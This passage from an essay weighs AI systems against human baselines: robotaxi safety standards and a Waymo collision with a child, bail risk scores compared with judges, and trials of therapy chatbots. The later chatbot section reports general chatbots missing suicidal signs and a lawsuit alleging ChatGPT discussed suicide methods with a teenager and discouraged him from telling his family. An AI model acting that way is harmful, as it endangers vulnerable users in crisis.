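Koopman and Widen also want manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards, which American law doesn't require them to do. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failing component. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing malfunctions but the design is inadequate. UL 4600 requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe.

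In 2024 the two thought standards were needed partly because robotaxi companies had driven too few miles for anyone to draw conclusions about deaths. That reason is weaker now for Waymo, though not for companies that have just begun. But a crash record reflects the software that produced it, and Koopman points out that any update or new city can change the risk. A fleet that shares one computer driver can also fail all at once, because of a bad update or a power cut that puts out the traffic lights, and past crashes may give no warning of this. Compliance with a standard shows only that engineers looked for such failures, and they may still have missed some.

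The remaining conditions concern fairness, especially while the technology is immature. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has unusually many emergency calls, which may explain much of this. Koopman and Widen add that people injured in poor areas are likely to receive less compensation, so companies might find it cheaper to test there. They also object to blaming the nearest human. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the test driver was distracted. Investigators found deep flaws in Uber's safety culture, but only the driver faced criminal charges. A company could avoid both kinds of unfairness without giving up much of the safety benefit.

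### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company said the child had stepped out from behind an SUV and the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo reported minor injuries, but police called it a "non-injury collision" in a statement carried by WRGA News (2026) and said the child had entered the road outside the crosswalk.

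In its statement in TribLive, Waymo defended the car by saying its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one moving at 6. electrive's *It did brake* (2026) criticised the company for making this comparison without expressing regret to the child or the family.

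The model was presumably NIEON, Waymo's always-attentive simulated driver, placed in the same situation as the robotaxi. The result is believable, because a computer could easily react a quarter of a second sooner than a person. If both drivers brake at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, a delay of about that length explains the difference between hitting the child at 14 miles per hour and at 6.

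But Koopman criticises NIEON for considering a driver's reactions only once a conflict is visible. A good driver might already have slowed down because of the surroundings. NHTSA (2026) noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Approach speed matters a great deal here. If the robotaxi had been doing just under 16 miles per hour instead of 17, and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child. A human driver with a one-second reaction time would have stopped in time from about 14. (These are rough estimates, which assume constant braking and the same movements by the child.)

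The comparison therefore shows, at most, that the car responded well once the child appeared. That is relevant to fault, because negligence depends on what a prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. But those circumstances include the approach to the school, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution near the school. The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the board had found no evidence of speeding, and Santa Monica Daily Press reported that the board was still working to determine the probable cause.

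We can't learn much about how safe Waymo's cars are in general from one collision and one well-handled emergency. The cars' safety record covers hundreds of millions of miles, and the company chooses which simulations to publish.

### How good the driver must be

Some lawmakers have chosen a higher standard than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "careful and competent" human driver as its benchmark. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping uses a similar benchmark and says the system should not expose the driver or other road users to greater risk. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes this as the dominant standard for automated vehicles and says it also appears in UN working documents.

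Changing Lanes objects that human driving kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, so matching it is not much of an achievement. This is a good objection to using the average driver as the standard, but a weaker one to using a careful and competent driver, because many of those deaths involve drivers who were neither. The better objection, which also applies to Waymo's simulated drivers, is that a machine could match a careful human and still hit people it should have avoided.

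Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by injured and bereaved people, demands much more. Its *Safety First, Always* proposes allowing full-scale commercial deployment only if automated vehicles have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers on average, and are no worse than human drivers in any single operating environment. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) compares the usual benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as wearing none.

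Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal, claims that Waymo already meets the tenfold requirement. Waymo does meet it for serious injuries, by the company's own count. But 82 per cent fewer injury crashes is a five- to sixfold improvement, and the 68 per cent fewer crashes that IIHS found is about a threefold one. Nobody yet knows the figure for deaths. If regulators applied the rule as written, no company could show today that it qualified.

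The argument about delay is strongest here. A seat belt that prevents four injuries in five is well worth wearing while engineers work on a better one. In response, the group would let systems that fall short of the tenfold target operate in supervised pilot projects, for example once they are two or four times safer than human drivers. The number of deaths the rule would cause therefore depends on how large the pilots can become and on whether the target makes companies improve faster than they otherwise would. There is no evidence yet on whether it does.

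The rule against being worse anywhere prevents a company from using safer districts to make up for a dangerous one. But a safe average within a district could still hide more danger to pedestrians, so the group also wants proof that the cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility aid.

Safety is hard to measure in each environment because splitting up the data leaves very few crashes in each. Changing Lanes suggests judging each environment by frequent events, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, and agreeing on minimum sample sizes beforehand. The test for deaths takes at least 275 million miles, but the same test for injury crashes could take as few as 800,000 miles, at Waymo's estimate of the human rate.

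### Public transport

All these standards compare one kind of car with another. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* presents public transport as the better alternative. It cites transport researcher Todd Litman, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. On these figures, a robotaxi would have to be ten times as safe as an ordinary car to match the bus. If it were only twice as safe, a passenger who switched to it from the bus would face five times the risk. Passenger deaths would then fall only if at least 45 of every 100 robotaxi passenger miles replaced car travel, assuming the rest replaced public transport.

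For this reason, Koopman wants to count deaths per head of population as well as deaths per mile. He adds the condition that robotaxis should not make the whole transport system more dangerous by increasing traffic or by taking so many passengers from buses and trains that services close.

The objection is strongest when a city has to choose, for instance between a bus lane and a robotaxi pick-up zone, or between two ways of spending the same money. It is weaker as a reason to ban robotaxis, because a city can permit them and still run more buses. It also has little bearing on journeys that no bus or train serves. A reader of Koopman's essay points out that where robotaxis let people make new trips, the extra risk has to be weighed against the value of those trips.

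## Bail algorithms compared with judges

Soon after police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides where that person will wait for trial. The judge can let them go home on a promise to return, keep them in jail, or set cash bail, a sum they must deposit to leave. The decision depends largely on whether the judge predicts that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. An algorithm can make the same prediction from a person's age and criminal record, and dozens of American jurisdictions already give judges such predictions as scores.

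The argument for these scores resembles the argument for robotaxis. Judges make mistakes, so a more accurate algorithm would keep fewer harmless people in jail and release fewer dangerous ones. But nobody can count a judge's mistakes the way insurers count crashes, and a person the state jails may be entitled to more than an accurate prediction.

### The people nobody released

A bail decision seems to depend on a forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella, which is useful only if it rains. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues used the umbrella example to describe this class of decisions. The best-known study of bail algorithms, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), used New York City court records to test how well a machine-learning algorithm could do the judge's forecasting.

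Court records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a judge jailed a man whom the algorithm rates as harmless. She may have been wrong, or she may have noticed something that isn't in the records, such as a threat he made in court. Comparing him with released men who have the same criminal record won't show whether she was wrong, since she may have released them because they made no threats.

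As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases at random to judges, some more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court or commit a crime. A stricter judge sees the same mix of people but releases only 80, of whom 15 do so. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. They know how all 90 behaved, so they don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If six of those ten were among the 18, only 12 failures remain. The algorithm then releases as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer failures.

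This works only for people whom at least the lenient judges released. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 42 per cent without increasing crime. It could do so while reducing the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, although violent crime also fell in the simulation.

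According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people who faced a serious one. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general policy but not their lapses.

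Laboratory comparisons are less one-sided. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial tool, predicts reoffending no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original experiment and also found that people and algorithms did about equally well. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when participants didn't learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges are closer to that situation, since they never find out what the people they jail would have done if released.

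### Judges who see a score

In Kleinberg's simulation, the algorithm replaced the judge. In real courts, the judge receives a score and may ignore it. Even an accurate score won't help if she overrides it when it is right.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Local rules then turn these ratings into a recommendation. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the PSA in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial.

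Randomisation avoids part of the problem of unknown outcomes, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. The share might be 70 in 100, though nobody knows the real figure. If the judge releases 60 of those 70 with the score and 58 without it, using the score spares two people in every 100 unnecessary bail. The difference would still be two if the real figure were 80.

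Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge the algorithm's recommendation didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, though the judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often, in 75.5 per cent of cases rather than 69.9. They also estimated that always following the score would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. They could estimate this because the judge had released many people against the score's recommendation, so there were records of what those people went on to do. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

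A score can also affect some defendants differently from others. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women regardless of risk, and stricter with men rated as risky. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases. Adding a risk estimate lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poor defendants from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent.

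The newest field evidence comes from a much larger randomised trial in four Utah counties, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score*. The two trials differ strikingly:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Score recommended against release without bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judges refused release without bail, not having seen the score | 25% | 82% |
| Judges refused release without bail, having seen the score | 26% | 76% |

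The algorithms' recommendations were about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, though the two tools aren't identical because the local rules differ. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Whether researchers find that an algorithm would impose bail on fewer people than judges do therefore depends heavily on which judges they study.

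### More accurate at what

In Utah, seeing the score led judges to release 24 per cent of people without bail, rather than 18 per cent. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because bail may change what a defendant does. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would do so only with bail, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would make more likely to offend, perhaps because a few weeks in jail cost them their job. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens if the court releases someone without bail, so it doesn't distinguish people whom bail would stop from people whom it wouldn't.

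Utah's judges also departed from the score's bail recommendation in about half of all cases, so the outcomes that made the Dane County comparison possible are mostly missing. Imai and colleagues relied instead on the unusual fact that Utah's judges decide from a file, without a hearing. The researchers had the same files, so they could plausibly assume that the judges had no further information. They found that the decisions made with the score look better the more weight one gives to the burden of cash bail, and that for some weightings the data don't show which decisions are better.

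Accuracy also depends on such weightings. Only about 5 per cent of the Dane County defendants committed a new violent crime, so predicting that nobody would do so would be right about 95 per cent of the time but would identify none of those who did. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the usual measure of accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not specify the level.

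Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how the choice between the judge and the score alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. For violent crime, the judge does better if imposing unnecessary bail on someone is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. If one such crime is considered worse than three unnecessary bail orders, the data don't clearly show which does better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score did not clearly do better than the judge at any of them.

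### The same mistake in every courtroom

An algorithm can make fewer mistakes than judges and still treat some people worse. Suppose judges wrongly jail 10 per cent of harmless defendants, and a court that followed an algorithm would wrongly jail 8 per cent. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated to each other, a harmless man who comes to court three times has a one in a thousand chance of being jailed all three times. But the algorithm's mistakes may always fall on the same people, such as those who missed a court date years ago for reasons that no longer apply. A man in that group would be jailed all three times. Moving to another county won't help him if the courts there use the same formula, and the PSA's formula is the same everywhere. The algorithm would then shift risk onto this group, as robotaxis could shift risk onto pedestrians.

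Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so a bail formula that relies on them can overestimate the risk posed by people from heavily policed districts in every state that adopts it. In Dane County, unnecessary bail under the risk score alone was an especially large problem for non-white defendants.

If every court followed one formula, its mistakes would also be harder to find. Kleinberg's method needed judges who disagreed, because the lenient ones released people whom the strict ones would have jailed. If every court jailed everybody above a certain score, nobody would learn how many of them would have come back for trial, and the formula's errors about them could continue for decades.

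A defender of algorithms can reply that judges' mistakes aren't independent either, because judges share the habit of giving too much weight to the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, using the same data as Kleinberg, that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. A harmless defendant jailed by a harsh judge also gets little comfort from knowing that a different judge might have released him. And a mistake in a formula can be fixed in every courtroom at once, like a fault in Waymo's software, whereas retraining hundreds of judges is slow and may not work.

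This reply is a convincing defence of using algorithms in some cases, but a less convincing defence of using them in all cases. Rambachan found that replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes was better than leaving the judges alone. When he replaced all of their decisions, the result depended on the policy's goals. Another study in the review found that some judges do better than the algorithm when they override it, apparently because they make good use of details such as aggravating circumstances. An average over all judges would hide both findings and leave out the option of using the algorithm only where judges predict badly.

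### Whether machines owe better explanations than people

Many critics object to risk scores because nobody can see how they work. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that this objection holds machines to a standard that people can't meet. A judge can't inspect her own brain, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision.

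Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who claimed to consider many things when setting bail, including a person's job and local ties, but who seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants made bail decisions.

Algorithms also differ in how open they are. The PSA report lists its nine inputs and the events in the defendant's record that produced them, so a lawyer can spot a conviction that belongs to someone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables that its maker doesn't disclose. If machines need only be as open as people, the PSA easily meets that standard, but COMPAS probably doesn't, because a lawyer can at least ask a judge a question.

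Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines, at least in some situations, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). One possible reason is that people know from long experience how other people go wrong. A judge may be tired, hurried or prejudiced, and courts have appeals partly for that reason. An algorithm may fail in ways that nobody expects, so someone has to look inside it to know when to distrust it. This is a good reason to be wary of a complex machine-learning model such as Kleinberg's, but a much weaker reason to be wary of a nine-item score that a clerk could work out by hand.

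Another possible reason is that a single formula affects far more people than a single judge. But that is true of rules in general, including the printed lists some courts use to set bail for each charge. A bad list would also cause the same mistakes in every courtroom that used it, so it deserves the same scrutiny as software. A formula's wide reach is mainly a reason to test its results before a state adopts it and while courts use it, which doesn't require explaining each decision.

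A stricter standard can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If Kleinberg's simulation is even roughly right, a court that rejects an algorithm as opaque will keep people in jail who could have gone home. The judge won't necessarily give those people a more accurate explanation.

Some of the demand for better machines may come from fear of blame. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) imagine a clinic that uses AI to help find cancer. On their illustrative scale, the AI raises the value of the clinic's results from 0.18 to 0.40. But the clinic gets extra blame for any missed cancer that the doctor would have found without the AI. Reviews uncover 80 per cent of these cases, but only 1 per cent of the cancers that the AI helped to find. With this blame and credit included, the value to the clinic falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 it gets without the AI, so the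 clinic does better not to use it, even though its patients do worse as a result.

Judges face a similar imbalance. A judge's mistake will be widely reported if she follows a score and releases someone who then kills, but it will probably go unnoticed if she ignores the score and jails someone harmless. Her fear of blame is understandable, but it isn't a reason to think that mistakes involving a machine do more harm to their victims.

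### Reasons and a hearing

Even if a score is accurate, doesn't single out any group, and is open to inspection, a man in jail could still complain that nobody listened to him. His record may show a missed court date but not that he was in hospital that day. At a hearing, he could explain this, and the judge could discount the missed date.

Better data could fix that error, but defendants may also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on whether hearings make courts more accurate. Even if hearings didn't improve predictions at all, because for every defendant with a true excuse there was another with a convincing lie, many people would still think it wrong for a state to lock someone up without letting him answer. If they are right, a lower error rate can't satisfy that claim.

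He may also have a claim to reasons. Zerilli's point about hidden motives matters less here than it first appears to. When a judge states in public that she is jailing a man because he threatened a witness, a higher court can check whether he did so and whether that is a lawful ground for jailing him. It can do this even if what really moved her was his tattoo. A high score gives a much thinner reason, namely that people with similar records often failed to return. (A judge who cites only the seriousness of the charge doesn't do much better.)

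Existing courts often fall short of this ideal. In Utah, the judge makes the first decision about release without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, so adding a score to the file took no hearing away from anyone. It is unfair to compare the score with a patient judge who listens to everybody if no such judge was available. But this parity argument shows only that someone who objects to the score for lack of a hearing should also object to Utah's existing procedure, and they can consistently ask for hearings in both cases.

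A court can keep its hearings and use the score only as advice, with the judge still responsible for giving reasons. This seems the most acceptable arrangement, but it may give up much of the benefit. The large gains in Kleinberg's simulation came from overruling judges. In Dane County, where the judge made the final decision, decisions were no more accurate with the score than without it.

### Better than the present court, or a better court

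De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that a model need only beat what an organisation does now. They cite a system for reducing pretrial incarceration, which its developers compared with the rule court services already used rather than with an ideal. The system led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. De Unánue and Sobrino also argue that an organisation has to admit its informal biases when it names its present practice, and that without a named baseline, opponents can always demand a slightly better model before anyone uses it.

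This is a sound reply to anyone who would reject an improvement for being imperfect, but it makes the standard depend on how bad the present court is. A county whose judges set bail for almost everyone could adopt a harsh algorithm and truthfully call it an improvement. Combining judges with algorithms doesn't remove this difficulty. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and an AI system can do better together than either would alone and still do very badly.

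A county can also change how its court works. In Santa Clara County, California, a pilot gave people earlier access to a lawyer. J-PAL, an anti-poverty research centre, reports that such schemes can reduce pretrial detention and improve case outcomes, though the pilot was small and not randomised. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) examines New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, and concludes that using jail less can strengthen public safety. The reforms there combined a risk score with programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail, so we can't tell from the results what the score contributed.

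The most radical change would be to end cash bail, as Illinois did in 2023. Suppose two women have the same risk score, and a judge sets bail at $1,000 for both. One pays and goes home, while the other has only $200 and spends weeks in jail. Even perfect predictions would not remove this difference. Comparing the algorithm with the judge also won't reveal the problem if both choose between release and cash bail.

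A state without cash bail would still have to predict who is too dangerous to release or too likely to flee, and a risk score might help with that. But its judges would choose between release and detention, and might be more careful about whom they lock up. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether a score improved on those judges' decisions.

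## Therapy chatbots compared with no treatment

Therapy chatbots are programs that talk with people about their problems as a therapist might. Their defenders argue that a chatbot need only be better than nothing, because many people with a mental illness get no treatment. About one person in eight worldwide has a mental illness, and only a fraction of those who need care receive it, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Researchers can always compare a bail algorithm with a judge, by contrast, because every defendant gets a decision from someone.

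### The best available human

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave this idea its best-known form in *The Best Available Human Standard*, an October 2023 post on his blog One Useful Thing. He proposed asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would solve a problem better than the best human able to help. He wrote that for many people "the Best Available Human is nobody."

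The standard is appealing largely because it compares AI with the options a person really has. Someone who can't afford a therapist gains nothing from hearing that a good one would do better. The standard can also count against AI, because someone who already has a good therapist shouldn't replace that therapist with a worse chatbot. The result therefore depends on the person's options, whereas a comparison with the average human gives the same result for everyone.

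But a chatbot that gives bad advice can be worse than no help at all. Mollick applied his standard mainly to business advice and coaching. He thought the risks were higher in mental health support, said that AI at the time couldn't yet provide that support well or safely, and called for careful study. McNeilly later restated the standard in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* and made similar exceptions. He was happy to consult AI instead of a lawyer when his neighbours argued over who should pay to repave their road, but would still want an excellent lawyer if the stakes were high.

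### The Therabot trial

The best-known test of a therapy chatbot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025), recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team had built for mental health treatment, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

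National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the changes in depression on a 27-point questionnaire:

| Average change since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | 3.5 points |
| After 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.7 points |

For the other conditions, the appraisal gives the results as effect sizes, which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is large. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. The effect on worries about weight was 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight. These estimates are imprecise. The last is compatible with anything from almost no effect (0.07) to a very large effect (1.18).

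Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent. That figure compares Therabot's users with themselves before the trial. After eight weeks, people on the waiting list had also improved, by more than half as many points, so the chatbot doesn't account for the whole fall. Doctors often count a drop of five points on the depression questionnaire as meaningful. Therabot's users improved by more than that on average, but by fewer than four points more than the waiting list.

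The trial also tested Therabot under staff supervision. Staff read its replies after it had sent them and contacted the user if something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad reply. Users sent 260 messages each on average, so bad replies were rare, at about one for every 2,100 messages. But 28 interventions among 106 people is more than one for every four users. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions over a similar period. That is far less work than giving a million people therapy, but it requires trained staff, and the health system doesn't have enough of them.

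### What a waiting list can show

People tend to sign up for a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. A waiting list lets researchers subtract this improvement. Heinz and colleagues assigned people at random, so the remaining difference is good evidence that having Therabot, with its daily prompts and staff, was better for these people than waiting.

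Doing better than a waiting list doesn't show that the therapy was responsible. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a new app to help may report feeling better. Daily attention from almost anything might also have helped. Waiting may even keep people from improving, if they put off dealing with their problem because they expect treatment soon. In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people assigned to no treatment. A chatbot's advantage over no treatment may therefore be smaller than its advantage over a waiting list.

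The people on this waiting list were also a poor match for people who have nobody to help them. About 27 per cent of the participants were already receiving treatment, and about 60 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. A trial that uses a waiting list as its control can't show how a chatbot compares with a therapist, a self-help book or another chatbot.

### Trials against something else

*Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a 2019 review, found five controlled studies in which chatbots reduced distress more than no treatment or written information did. The studies that compared them with another chatbot or with human therapy didn't find them superior.

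The largest recent trial with a human alternative took place in Israel in 2025. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), covers 977 students in what appears to be the same trial and gives the average scores, where higher means worse:

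| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Depression before | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai was clearly better than group therapy for anxiety, but it was convincingly better only than the waiting list for depression. Neither treatment made a difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

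The result for anxiety is less impressive than "better than human therapy" sounds, because group therapy did no better than the waiting list. Students attended ten of the twelve group sessions on average, so low attendance doesn't explain this. Among those who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57 per cent of Kai's users fell below the threshold, compared with 10 per cent in group therapy and 7 per cent on the waiting list. A therapy that helps so few people doesn't represent good treatment. The researchers registered a second experiment that compares Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

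More than half of Kai's advantage also came from students on the waiting list getting worse during what the lead researcher called a prolonged period of national stress. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that she is also the chief psychologist of the company behind Kai. As in the Therabot trial, the software had human backup. Licensed clinicians reviewed any message it flagged as a sign of acute distress.

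Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, a comparison that matters more to most users. They assigned 185 adults to one of the two chatbots or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, and the therapy chatbot did almost exactly as well as ChatGPT. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them. Still, anyone selling a therapy chatbot based on a waiting-list trial should have to explain why a customer wouldn't do just as well with a free general-purpose one.

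### Harm from general-purpose chatbots

No clinicians read ChatGPT's replies, and there is good evidence that such programs handle emergencies badly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites one analysis in which general chatbots used as therapists often missed signs of suicidal thinking and sometimes gave harmful answers. In a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, some chatbots simply answered a factual question that hinted the user was planning suicide.

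How bad these failures are depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A user whose hint is missed is no worse off than with no chatbot, unless they would otherwise have told a friend or rung a crisis line. But a chatbot that encourages someone to stay silent, or agrees with a delusion, is worse than nothing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

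Individual cases can't show how often this happens. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in any given week, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may be alive because of it, but nobody has published a count of either group.

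Trials are too small to detect rare disasters, so they can't establish whether therapy chatbots are better than no treatment. Even if none of the 106 people who used Therabot in its trial had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could have been almost 3 in 100. The trial also had staff to catch the worst replies, so it provides little evidence of what the same software would do alone.

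### The AZT trials

Doctors had a famous argument in the 1990s about testing treatments against no treatment, with much more at stake than with therapy chatbots. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25 per cent to 8 per cent. The mothers took it for weeks during pregnancy and received it through a drip in labour, and the babies had it for six weeks after birth. The treatment cost about $800 for each mother and child, which poor countries couldn't afford. Researchers therefore began testing much shorter courses of AZT and other cheap treatments, mostly in Africa and Asia, and usually compared them with a placebo.

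Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, condemned these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. In 15 of the 16 trials they found in developing countries, some women received no antiretroviral drugs, although AZT was already known to work. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one. In an editorial in the same issue, Marcia Angell argued that a placebo group is acceptable only if no effective treatment is known, and that researchers are responsible for the people in that group. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated to observe them.

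Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies that had paid for many of the trials, replied that the women would otherwise have received nothing. In Malawi, AZT for one mother and her child cost more than 600 times the country's yearly health spending per person. Many women also first saw a doctor too late in pregnancy for the long course. Health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than what they had. Comparing it with the long course might not show this, because a short course that was worse than the long one could still be much better than nothing, or it could be useless.

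The two sides were partly answering different questions. On the question of what a trial should compare, the defenders had a strong point. In a placebo trial in Thailand, the short course halved transmission, from 18.9 to 9.4 per cent. Without a placebo group, researchers might have compared that 9.4 per cent with the 25 per cent of untreated mothers in the earlier trial and concluded that the short course prevented over 60 per cent of infections. But trials without placebos could also produce useful results. Another trial in Thailand gave every woman AZT and varied the length of the course. It soon showed that the shortest course was clearly worse, and the researchers stopped using it.

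The other question was what the women were owed, which no trial result could settle. Varmus and Satcher could argue that the placebo left nobody worse off than if there had been no trial. This is the reasoning behind the nonworseness claim, and it has the same weakness, because the researchers did run a trial. Lurie and Wolfe also pointed out that local women went without AZT largely because of the price its maker charged. Treating the lack of the drug as the local standard of care presented the effect of a company's pricing decision as a fact about Africa.

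A waiting-list control group in a therapy chatbot trial is much easier to defend than a placebo was in those trials. The people on the list lose a few weeks, and they may seek other help in the meantime. It is even the right comparison for a charity deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to people who have no treatment. But an insurer that owes its members therapy and has too few therapists under contract can't use the same trial to claim it has given them what they paid for.

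### Who would otherwise have nothing

Some people who use a therapy chatbot would otherwise talk to a different chatbot. According to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*, more than five million young Americans have sought mental health advice from generative AI. For them, a supervised product like Therabot could be an improvement because somebody would notice an emergency, even if the product were no better at relieving depression than what they use now.

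Some people who use a therapy chatbot would otherwise have seen a clinician. In *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI decreases intentions to exclusively seek human therapy*, 1,175 people described a personal problem and then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which acted as either a therapist or a neutral interviewer. Those who talked to the AI therapist felt better about their problem but were less willing to see a human therapist. Dolan reports that Kai's users likewise became less likely to say they would seek therapy. These are stated intentions, and nobody has yet followed such people to see whether they stay away from human therapists.

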